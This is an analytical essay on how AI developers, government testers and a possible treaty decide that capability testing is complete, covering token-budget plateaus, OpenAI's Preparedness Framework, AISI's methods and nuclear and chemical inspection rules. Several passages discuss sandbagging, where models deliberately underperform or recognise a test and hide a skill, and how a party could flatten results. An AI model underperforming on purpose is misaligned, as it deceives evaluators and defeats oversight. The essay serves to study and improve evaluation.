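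Newer results support this. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) studied eleven models designed to underperform. Its method, which works on the model's internals, recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between the lowered score and the honest one, about as much as fine-tuning did. The paper on attention heads also raised the scores of underperforming models by intervening on their internals, with almost no effect on their performance when they were not holding back.

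All of this research used models that people had made to underperform, so the researchers knew the models' true skill level and could check how much of it they had recovered. Nobody knows the true skill level of an ordinary model. AISI thinks a model that underperformed on its own would probably have to reason about when and how to do it, which might make it easier to catch.

The methods that work also involve training the model, which outside testers often cannot do. Developers do not always grant the necessary access, and correct examples are difficult to write for a long, open-ended task such as breaking into a company's network. For a tester who can only send prompts and read replies, a flat curve is therefore almost no evidence against sandbagging. In Kaur's notation, *q*₁, the chance that such a test would reveal the hidden skill, is close to zero. A flat curve is much stronger evidence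 when the tester has training access and a positive control, although its strength still depends on how closely the control resembles the model under test.

### When a real plateau ends

A plateau can be genuine on the day of the test and out of date a few months later. For example, AISI dates to November 2025 the point at which new models stopped levelling off early in hacking tests. A modest token cap set in October 2025, based on earlier curves, would have been adequate for the models then on the market but too low for those released the following month.

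This is a problem for advice from the joint exercise. Seah and colleagues suggest testing a comparable model beforehand to find the point of diminishing returns, then setting the token limit past it. They add that the limit may not suit more capable models. The advice works as long as the two models are comparable, but a tester can only find that out by running the new model with a higher token limit.

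A plateau can also end without any change to the model. In AISI's experiment with Irregular, larger token budgets produced substantial gains in older models too, though part of that improvement may have come from the added tool for keeping track of more history rather than from the extra tokens. For a model whose weights are public, this risk continues indefinitely, because anyone can attach a newer scaffold to it and the developer cannot withdraw it.

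Falling prices have a similar effect on any plateau that a tester accepted because going further cost too much. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that, by AISI's figures, a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.5, so an attacker could buy similar performance for a little over half the price. The Opus attempt cost about 71 times as much as the DeepSeek one, but cheaper tokens are not necessarily as useful, and the price doesn't show how far DeepSeek's model gets.

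Testers who base a finding on what an attacker can afford should therefore report the token price and the date, along with the exact version of the model and the scaffold. They can also keep the tasks the model failed and rerun a sample whenever a new scaffold appears or prices fall sharply. A single new success would show that the old plateau no longer holds for that set-up.

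## How do AI developers and government testers decide today that they have tested enough?

Testers have to stop before they can check for every one of these problems. Company safety policies tend to state an aim for testing without saying when to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation as a shared feature of the policies, describing it as an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model. Readers have to look at the procedures to find out what ends the testing.

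Developers and government testers use four rules, mostly without stating them. The first is to try to match the effort of a plausible attacker. The second is to work through a fixed set of tests or a fixed budget. The third is to raise the budget until the model stops solving new tasks. Under the fourth, a developer can stop early and treat a threshold as crossed because it cannot rule that out. OpenAI follows the first, second and fourth rules at different points, and AISI is working on the third.

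### Matching the attacker

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide how dangerous a model is. The framework sets a High and a Critical threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for cybersecurity, and for AI that improves itself. Each threshold is based on a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and how. OpenAI commits to tests that approximate everything the attacker in the threat model could get the AI model to do.

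Testers run the model at its most capable settings, in a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and with the "best presently-available scaffolds". Testing must also reflect the access an attacker is likely to have, so testers should fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights.

These conditions deal with refusals and weak scaffolds, two common causes of a false plateau. They don't specify a token budget, a number of attempts or hours of expert work, so two teams could both follow them while one stopped at $10 per attempt and the other continued to $10,000.

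The attacker that testers have to consider also depends on the threshold. OpenAI's High biological threshold concerns novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while one route to Critical involves an expert. A novice probably wouldn't build a good scaffold or pay for 1,000 attempts. To avoid testing too little, OpenAI aims for the high end of what attackers would do, but someone still has to decide how high that is. The Critical cybersecurity threshold is meant to cover attacks on military and industrial systems, and a government planning such an attack could outspend any tester.

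In older guidance, METR (2024) advised at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, and ideally as much elicitation as possible. METR called these recommendations reasoned guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation that way. Testers who follow the advice to do as much as possible stop only when they run out of money or time. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledged this difficulty in 2025, when they found no obvious stopping point.

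Testers who fine-tune a model only when its weights will be released may miss hidden skills. In the sandbagging experiments, training on a correct example was the method that reliably recovered those skills, and a test matched to an attacker without access to the weights may leave it out. OpenAI handles sandbagging separately, as a research category. It plans to respond with either an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. It does not explain there how to calculate the bound.

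For ordinary results, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, since scaffolds keep improving. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that evaluations do give a lower bound but are meant to give an upper one. The objection is fair, because releasing a model without extra safeguards requires an upper bound on its capabilities. OpenAI promises to take the uncertainty into account, but readers can't tell how much allowance it made without a figure, such as a 20-point margin below the threshold.

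### Working through a fixed set of tests

Before release, every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. If no score has crossed its threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a deep dive, which might involve expert attackers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

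If a model scores low, testing can therefore end when the suite is complete. The amount of testing effort depends on how OpenAI built the suite, and testers need not consider the shape of the model's elicitation curve. As with the threshold-crossing rule, the lowest-scoring models get the least scrutiny.

Developers and testers work this way because new models come out quickly. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to validate them. AISI also says that evaluations are getting longer and more expensive while release cycles leave less time to run them.

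OpenAI wants its tests to have high recall, meaning they catch most of the models that are over a threshold. Recall is close to what Kaur calls *q*₁, and measuring it requires models known to be over the threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI had no model at the Critical level, so it had no positive control of its own for that threshold. GPT-6 Astra, which it placed there in September 2026, could now serve as one. If OpenAI ran the automated cybersecurity tests on Astra with token limits from 100,000 to 100 million, it would learn the smallest limit at which they would have flagged the model.

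Government testers use fixed limits too. AISI says that caps on turns, tokens, time or spending keep tests affordable and comparable, but that testers who use them are assuming a larger budget would make little difference. AISI reports that raising the budget for one recent model from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened its 80% time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. If the danger threshold had been one hour, the tester would have cleared the model at the smaller budget and flagged it at the larger one.

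Some events reopen a finished evaluation. Under OpenAI's framework, these include allowing customers to fine-tune a model, releasing its weights, or adding significant features, if the change means the existing capabilities report no longer reasonably applies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card, the safety report published with the model, about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Such agents can work well past the token limit of most tests, so their release is a good time to ask whether the original limits were high enough.

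Other changes usually leave the finding in place. If a model was found to be below High, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for its fine-tuned, compressed or distilled versions, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain. This saves a lot of repeated work, but a skill the testers missed in the original could pass unexamined into every version derived from it.

### Raising the budget until the model solves nothing new

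AISI's recent work comes closest to testing until results stop improving with more compute. AISI now runs leading models at several compute budgets, with very large ones for the hardest tasks. At each budget it reports reach (which tasks a model can solve at all) and reliability (how consistently it solves them). It is trying to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether reach has stopped rising with more compute. This is meant to distinguish a model that lacks a skill from one that had too little compute to show it.

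Suppose a new model breaks into 38 of the 100 practice servers at least once with 10 million tokens per attempt, 44 with 20 million, and the same 44 with 40 million. The minimum informative budget would be about 20 million tokens. If the other 56 servers are beyond the model, its average score in this set-up cannot exceed 44, however reliable it becomes. It would then miss a threshold of 50 even if its average were still rising. A plateau in reach can therefore show that a model will stay below a threshold when its average score alone cannot.

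The weakness of this method is that a count based on few attempts can miss servers the model can break into. Suppose the model can break into three more servers, but only with 40 million tokens, and then only one time in ten. A tester who makes five attempts at each server has a 21% chance of seeing no success on any of them, and would then settle on a budget that is too small. The three servers would add only 0.3 points to an average score, but a patient attacker would eventually get into all of them. AISI's July 2026 account gives no criterion for how many attempts, or how large an increase in budget, must pass without a new success before testing stops.

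The right token budget also varies greatly between tests. The HealthBench curves flattened within 16,000 tokens, but on AISI's own hacking tasks the latest models' scores were still rising beyond 100 million. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

AISI's figures for Claude Opus on simulated network attacks imply a price of roughly $850 per billion tokens. At a billion tokens per attempt, five attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost about $425,000 for one model. AISI is therefore also looking for ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, which it lists as an open question.

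A budget that was informative for one model may not be for its successor. Newer models do better overall, but they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Testers can easily identify tasks that a new model fails but an older one solved. These tasks are good candidates for a rerun with more tokens or a different scaffold, because they are known to be solvable.

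As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no follow-up post on minimum informative budgets, though AISI had released optstop, which saves computation by stopping a test once its score is precise. In its July post, AISI said that a further technical paper, on how test-time scaling curves break down into their parts, was forthcoming.

### Assuming the threshold is crossed

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company made this decision the night before, after internal evaluations "over the past few days" and expert assessments.

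Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would expand its testing and security before any release and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model that has reached Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was at that level. For a model that only appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI commits to start work on safeguards without waiting for a formal decision, and slowing development is consistent with that.

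On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further evidence and evaluations had led the company to believe that Astra meets the threshold. OpenAI believes that, given suitable tools and access, the model can discover new vulnerabilities in many strongly defended systems and build working attacks on them without human direction. The August decision had let OpenAI act on the risk before it reached this conclusion.

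In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical, the most dangerous level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company was still rewriting it, because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been only hypothetical in the existing version. OpenAI was therefore revising its rules for Critical while deciding whether a model had reached that level.

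A rule that applies whenever testers cannot rule out a capability needs some limit, or it would apply to every model. If Scher is right that nobody can put a firm upper bound on what today's models could do, then strictly nobody can rule out any capability. The framework's section on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold gives no probability and refers to holistic judgment of all the evidence.

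A developer could use Kaur's formula to set one. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model is above the threshold, and consider it a hundred times worse to release a dangerous model without safeguards than to add safeguards it did not need. They should assume the model is above the threshold unless the chance falls below about 1%, which requires evidence that cuts the odds 25-fold. If each run of the test procedure would reveal the capability half the time when it is present, and never when it is absent, five independent runs that all fail to reveal it are enough.

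Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the procedure cannot work on this model at all. Testing can then cut the odds that the model is dangerous by at most tenfold, and the chance that it is dangerous never falls below about 2.4%. More runs of the same procedure would be wasted, so the testers should add the safeguards or find a procedure with different weaknesses. Stopping early is the right choice here, even though the tests have shown little about the model.

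An announcement like the one in August is also easier to believe than a claim that a model is safe, because it commits the company to delay and expense. But it partly serves the company's interest, since calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how capable it is.

### What an outsider can verify

The announcements and their dates are public, but most of the testing effort behind them is not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The weakest area was risk analysis and evaluation, where a company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score only 39%.

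Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments. Companies qualify many significant steps with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". The scores depend on judgment and measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. They also predate the documents companies published in 2026.

Those documents increasingly have legal weight. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the EU AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish theirs and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices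 fit both sets of rules. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation, but the newer document includes a risk tier for harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not cover. Testers therefore cannot take a threshold or an elicitation standard for manipulation from the Preparedness Framework.

A regulator trying to enforce an elicitation clause would need observable evidence, and the clause about the best available scaffolds allows a limited check. If a public scaffold that existed at the time gets a higher score from the same model on the same public benchmark than OpenAI reported, OpenAI did not use the best one. This check does not work for private tests, or for dangerous tasks that the public version of the model refuses.

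| Rule in use | What is public | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Match the attacker (OpenAI) | The conditions for testing | Whether a better scaffold existed, on public benchmarks |
| Complete a fixed suite (OpenAI) | The scope of testing and the results, sometimes redacted | Whether OpenAI tested each category, but the effort only if the report states it |
| Keep to a fixed cap (AISI) | The token limit and the scores | Whether other testers found gains above that limit |
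| Raise the budget until reach stops rising (AISI) | Curves of score against tokens | Whether the curve was still rising, and on public benchmarks whether it can be reproduced |
| Assume the threshold is crossed (OpenAI) | A dated announcement | When OpenAI decided, but not how close other models came |

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, but it may summarise or redact them. The promise does not cover attempts or token budgets, and most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues collected left out the budget. Outside testing of capabilities takes place only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it, and when it is "available and feasible".

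Outsiders have since gained more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, the four groups can see intermediate versions of models, source code and evaluation data, and can talk to the researchers responsible. An assessor with that access could count the tokens, attempts and hours behind a threshold decision.

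The assignments that ITPro describes cover subjects other than testing effort. Apollo will study whether models could work covertly against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce comes closest to auditing testing effort, since it will look for what is missing from OpenAI's evaluations, but only from the alignment evaluations.

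## How do arms-control inspectors decide that an inspection is complete?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, made its first inspection in 1962, long before anyone tested AI models. A country under inspection usually wants the inspectors to leave soon, while its rivals want them to keep looking. Treaties therefore rarely rely on the inspectors' judgement alone to decide when an inspection is complete. They use three kinds of criterion: a required probability of detecting a violation, a time limit, and a finding that others can later review. Some inspections are subject to more than one.

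### Fixing the sample in advance

The IAEA's system of checks, called safeguards, is in force and covered 190 countries in 2024. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) has no legal status but describes the agency's practice in detail. The starting point is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive device. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

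Inspectors at a nuclear site traditionally must do enough to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material over an accounting period, and must visit often enough to catch a sudden diversion in time. How often they visit depends on how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

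The agency does not need to check every item at each visit. It chooses a detection probability, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%, and calculates the sample from it:

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*)), rounded up

Here *n* is the number of items to check, *N* is the number of items in the store, and β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion. *D* is the smallest number of falsified items that would add up to a significant quantity.

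A hypothetical store holds 200 sealed containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A thief who wants 8 kg has to empty at least four of them, so *D* is 4. If a broken seal always shows and the inspector checks a fraction *f* of the containers, the inspector misses each emptied one with probability 1 − *f* and misses all four with probability about (1 − *f*)⁴. For a detection probability of 90%, the probability of missing all four must be 0.1. The fourth root of 0.1 is 0.562, so *f* is 0.438 and the inspector has to check 88 containers.

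| Containers falsified | Sample for 20% detection | Sample for 50% detection | Sample for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| 4 | 11 | 32 | 88 |
| 16 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

The sample shrinks as the number of falsified containers grows, because the inspector needs to find only one of them. When that number is large, the formula for 95% detection reduces to the rule of three, with *D*/*N* as the rate. An inspector is therefore more likely to check a container that has been tampered with if a thief takes half a kilogram from each of 16 containers than if the thief empties a few. But if the thief could replace the seals, the inspector would have to measure the contents, and a container missing a quarter of its plutonium is harder to recognise than an empty one. The agency therefore divides its sample among several methods, using quick checks to find empty items and more precise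 measurements to find small losses.

The calculation simplifies the problem. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, which describes how inspectors learn the method, lists constant mass and equal diversion among the method's basic assumptions. So in the example, every container holds 2 kg and the thief takes the same amount from each one.

Safeguards agreements also limit inspection time. Routine inspections of a sealed store may take up to 50 person-days a year, and a person-day is at most eight hours of access for one inspector. If the sample contains a falsified item, the agency draws up a further sampling plan, which lengthens the inspection.

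### What the formula needs

The formula requires a population that inspectors can count. A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has to report all its nuclear material, and operators list every batch when they take stock, so inspectors can number the containers and choose among them at random. They also know that a thief cannot remove 8 kg without falsifying at least four of the 200.

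This condition fails when the list is incomplete. In the 1990s the agency had to strengthen its system after the discovery of undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations in some countries with comprehensive agreements. No sample of the declared containers, however large, could have revealed them. The agency's response included the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which countries provide more information and access. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and analyse the samples for traces of nuclear work. These measures make an undeclared programme harder to hide, but nobody has a list of undeclared sites to sample from, so the formula has no value for *N*.

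Inspectors also need to know how likely a check is to detect a falsified item, which the agency calls the identification probability. The agency estimates the accuracy of its measurements from past inspections in which the operator and the inspector measured the same items. In the example, the identification probability was 100% because a broken seal always showed. If it is only 80%, a sample of 88 containers gives a detection probability of about 83%, and the inspector needs to check about 110 to get back to 90%. If it is only 40%, checking all 200 containers once gives a detection probability of just 87%.

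A second check of the same containers would raise that figure if the errors were random, but not if the instrument made the same mistake every time. To use the formula for any other kind of test, the testers would need a complete list of the places where a violation could be and a measured success rate for their checks.

### A conclusion that lasts a year

After inspectors complete their sample, the agency must still judge whether the country has kept its promises. The agency usually sends the country a statement of results within 60 days of an inspection, but the statement is preliminary because staff may still be evaluating the data. A group of staff then assesses everything the agency knows about the country, including its declarations, the inspection results and public information such as satellite images. Internal committees review the group's findings. The agency draws a conclusion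 for each country, reviews it every year and reports it to the Board of Governors, its body of member governments.

How much the IAEA can conclude depends on its access. In 2024, 137 countries had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of these countries, the IAEA reached what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could reach a conclusion only about the material they had declared.

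In India, Israel and Pakistan, safeguards apply only to particular items. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the conclusion that these items had remained in peaceful activities. That conclusion does not cover the rest of those countries' nuclear programmes, and India and Pakistan have openly tested nuclear weapons.

To draw the broader conclusion, the agency must evaluate all the available information and find no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. It can attach a detection probability to its sampling of declared containers, but the conclusion also depends on how well its staff interpret less structured evidence. The annual review therefore matters, because new information can change the conclusion even if every earlier sample was the right size.

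The IAEA can reopen a question in several ways. If it considers a country's information inadequate, it may seek a special inspection, which can go beyond the routine limits on effort and access. It must consult the country first. The agency's board can also ask for a fresh assessment. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) is a response to one such request, which covered past and present questions about possible undeclared material in Iran.

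Sometimes the agency reaches no conclusion. According to the European Union, this happened for 2025 with material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. The agency was also unable to draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine again. The agency's procedures treat a denial of access, or a failure to meet a safeguards objective for any reason, as a possible anomaly. An incomplete inspection should therefore be investigated, and the country cannot count it as a clean result.

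### A limit of 84 hours

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection of a particular site. The inspection may last no more than 84 hours unless the inspected country agrees to extend it, so inspectors must stop at the limit even if they still suspect a violation. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the full procedure.

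The country can also delay the start by taking up to 36 hours after the team arrives to bring the inspectors to the edge of the site. If the two sides disagree about where the boundary runs, they can negotiate there for another 72 hours, so the inspectors may wait 108 hours before they go inside. In the meantime, the inspectors can monitor the exits, inspect departing vehicles other than personal cars, and take air and soil samples around the perimeter.

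Once inside, the team has to start with the least intrusive methods that it thinks will work. The country may cover sensitive equipment and ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings to enter. If they may enter 10 of 40 buildings and only one contains evidence, choosing at random gives them a 25% chance of entering it. The rules set no minimum for that chance, so the inspection can end on time even if it was unlikely to find the evidence.

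The team's report must describe the access and cooperation it received and how far these allowed it to fulfil its mandate. The Executive Council, a committee of member governments, then reviews the findings and decides what the evidence means. The visit ends when time runs out, before the Council makes that decision.

A time limit is easy to enforce because both sides can check it, and it protects a country from an open-ended search of its military or commercial sites. But reaching the limit doesn't show whether the inspectors have done enough, and a country that expects an inspection of at most 84 hours can plan its concealment around that. No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2024, so it is unknown how well the limit works in a real dispute.

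The convention is more flexible about investigations of alleged chemical attacks, where fighting may keep inspectors away. Under *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, another part of the same annex, the inspection period can continue, if necessary, until the team has safe access and has concluded its mission. This comes closest to letting inspectors decide when they have finished, but the extension is meant to deal with danger at the site, and the text does not define when a mission is concluded.

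### Sixty days, or 130

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, which bans all nuclear explosions, uses a time limit and votes by member governments to decide when an inspection ends. It opened for signature in 1996, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) lists it as not in force, so the rules below have never governed a real inspection. It can take effect only after all 44 countries on a fixed list have ratified it. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) reports that inspectors have practised the treaty's on-site inspections and that another exercise was due in 2025.

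An on-site inspection could last up to 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension. The team would send a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval, and work would continue unless a majority of the treaty's Executive Council voted to stop it. To get an extension, the team would have to explain what it still planned to do and win a majority vote of the Council. The team could also recommend stopping early, and the inspection would then end unless two-thirds of the Council rejected the recommendation.

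These voting rules give the inspectors' opinion more weight than it has in a challenge inspection. The team's advice to stop would normally prevail, but the team could not extend the inspection on its own. The inspected country cannot veto an extension, whereas the chemical weapons rules require its agreement. The country could still restrict access to parts of the area, but it would then have to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance in other ways.

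After the inspection, the inspected country would have 48 hours to comment on the draft report, and the team could attach any differing observations by its members. The Council would then consider whether anyone had broken the treaty and whether the country that asked for the inspection had abused its right to do so. A government that made a frivolous request might have to pay for the preparations or lose the right to request inspections for a time.

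## Could a plateau be the agreed criterion for completing a treaty evaluation?

Nuclear and chemical inspectors work from rules that governments spent years negotiating, but no comparable rules exist for AI. As of early December 2026, governments exchange information and testing methods, but none of the arrangements below requires one country to let another test its models.

### What governments have agreed so far

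In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By China's account, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the two sides will discuss AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went a little further on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The AI result that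 Bessent stressed afterwards, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, did not concern evaluations.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the US-China talks to produce little more than a way for the two governments to notify each other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that even for this, both governments would first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other.

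Cooperation on testing is more advanced among the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group behind the joint exercise on Cybench and Intercode. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The exercise was not an inspection of anyone's model, and Seah and colleagues say it was mainly about testing methods, with the results and the models' capabilities secondary.

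The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators who refine a test as they go record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Under a treaty, such a record could show how the score responded to the testers' work. But the guide is advice for outside evaluators, and it does not cover agentic evaluations, such as long hacking tests, or the interpretation of results.

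Members had already discussed their disagreements. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists two questions a treaty would have to answer: which measures evaluators should prioritize when they cannot do everything, including in elicitation, and which information they should share. In *Best Practice*, the Network adds a third, whether versions of an evaluation that use less computation count as good practice.

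Other arrangements are bilateral or domestic. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announces that the two countries' institutes will share information about capabilities and collaborate on evaluation practice. Stanciuc's (2026) *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reports that the US framework for testing models' hacking ability is voluntary. The EU's Code of Practice requires more. According to a footnote in the Network's guide, evaluations under the code must be reproducible and show that their results hold both within the test and in real conditions. These duties apply to the developers that sign the code and do not give one government the right to inspect another.

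The Jakarta Post reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI at the top of the agenda when the UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes for a global agreement.

### Testing a plateau against what the parties need

Suppose State A and State B agree that neither will release a model that can break into the practice servers on at least half its attempts, and B's testers are examining A's model. Under the simplest plateau criterion, the test would be complete once the slope *g* fell below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, and A could release the model if its score was then below 50.

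Both sides can agree on a plateau rule before anyone sees the model. Kaur argues for this by comparison with medicine, where early approvals treated a lack of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and regulators later began to require adequately sized trials with plans registered in advance. But a plateau rule only sets a condition for stopping, and some models never meet it. Five models attempted The Last Ones, the simulated network attack. Under this rule, testing would have been complete for the one that probably got stuck and the one that had nearly finished, but incomplete for the other three.

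The best argument for the rule is that it is easy to compute. Each attempt needs only three entries in a shared log: the task, the final score, and the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. Anyone can calculate the slope from these entries, in the same unit for every model and with the same formula whoever ran the test.

Two honest teams applying the same formula can reach opposite verdicts. If a model's true slope is 2 points and each team makes 355 attempts, each has a 37% chance of judging the curve flat, so they would disagree about 47% of the time. With 1,000 attempts each, they would still disagree about a quarter of the time.

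The two countries' models may not get an equally fair test either. The Network's guide tells evaluators to score all models the same way, but allows for different prompts and settings where these are needed to find out what a model can do. If B's team writes prompts that suit B's models, A's model may level off lower than it should, and A would have no incentive to object.

A plateau is also easy to fake, because it depends on so few successes. Suppose A runs the test on its own machines, and B's inspectors can open any transcript they choose and always recognise a falsified one. The IAEA's sampling formula can be used to calculate how many transcripts they must open for a 90% chance of catching A.

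| What A wants to hide, in 1,000 attempts | Successes A has to falsify | Transcripts B has to open |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 55, to bring it below 50 | 51 | 45 |
| A slope of 3.3, to bring it below 1 | 7 | 281 |

In the second row, ten attempts succeeded in the second half of the token budget, and A needs to report seven of them as failures. B can save some work by sampling only from reported failures that ran past the halfway mark, but a false slope is still much harder to detect than a false score.

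If A also supplies the model and the computers, it can flatten the curve without falsifying any transcripts. It can submit a weaker version, slow its servers so that long attempts hit a time limit, or train the model to underperform. B could include some tasks that the public version of the model is known to solve, but a few failures on those would prove little, since AISI found that newer models sometimes fail tasks that older ones solved. More testers would not necessarily help. Kaur points out that if a model recognises a test and follows one strategy throughout, that strategy limits what the evidence can reveal, however many sources it comes from.

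The cost of waiting for a plateau has no upper limit, because each tenfold increase in the token limit makes testing ten times as expensive. AISI paid roughly $10 for an attempt with a 50-million-token limit. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would cost about $20,000 at 100 million tokens, $200,000 at 1 billion and $2 million at 10 billion. Governments can afford the first few increases, but they would probably be less willing to sign a treaty that did not specify how many would be required.

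Secrecy is a smaller problem for a plateau than for most other criteria, because the three entries per attempt reveal almost nothing about how A's model works or how B's scaffold attacks it. A could also give B a digital fingerprint of every transcript when the attempt ends, then open only the transcripts that B selects. B could use the fingerprints to check that A had not edited them.

When the curve is flat, someone has to explain why, and only the transcripts show whether the model lacked the skill, ran into a broken server or gave up. The transcripts may also contain working attacks that neither side wants the other to read. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to the Network's series, argues that reports should contain enough information for others to understand and trust the results, but rivals may most want to protect the information that would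 create that trust.

### Who wants to stop and who wants to continue

The inspected state benefits from an early plateau. If it may declare the test complete at the first flat reading, it can choose when to check and keep checking until chance produces one, without having to cheat.

A also knows its own model best. Its engineers may know that a certain tool doubles the model's score on break-ins, and the treaty gives them no reason to mention it.

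As the rival, B gains from endless testing, because every extra week delays A's release and teaches B's engineers more about the model. B can always say it has one more scaffold to try, and, as Scher's argument implies, nobody can prove that the next one would fail.

Making B pay for extra rounds would help only a little. If each round cost $2 million and took four weeks, and each week of delay cost A's developer $50 million, B would spend $2 million per round to cost that developer $200 million. The treaty would need a limit on the number of rounds as well as a fee.

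B also has a reason to stop early. If its engineers have found an unusually good scaffold, using it in the test would reveal the method to A. B may prefer to keep the method secret and let the model pass, especially if it plans to use the method itself. The two states may also collude tacitly. If each has a model awaiting inspection, each may accept a quick plateau from the other, and outsiders would see two completed evaluations.

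Both parties' incentives depend on how the treaty treats an inconclusive test. If an inconclusive result allows release, A gains by making the test uninformative, for example by restricting access. If it blocks release, B gains by doing so, for example by claiming server faults. The treaty can reduce both incentives by basing the consequence on the cause. When A has obstructed the test, the model should count as over the threshold, much as the IAEA treats a denial of access as a possible anomaly. When B's team has spoiled it, B should pay for a repeat with a fixed end date. If neither is to blame, the parties need a default they chose before the test.

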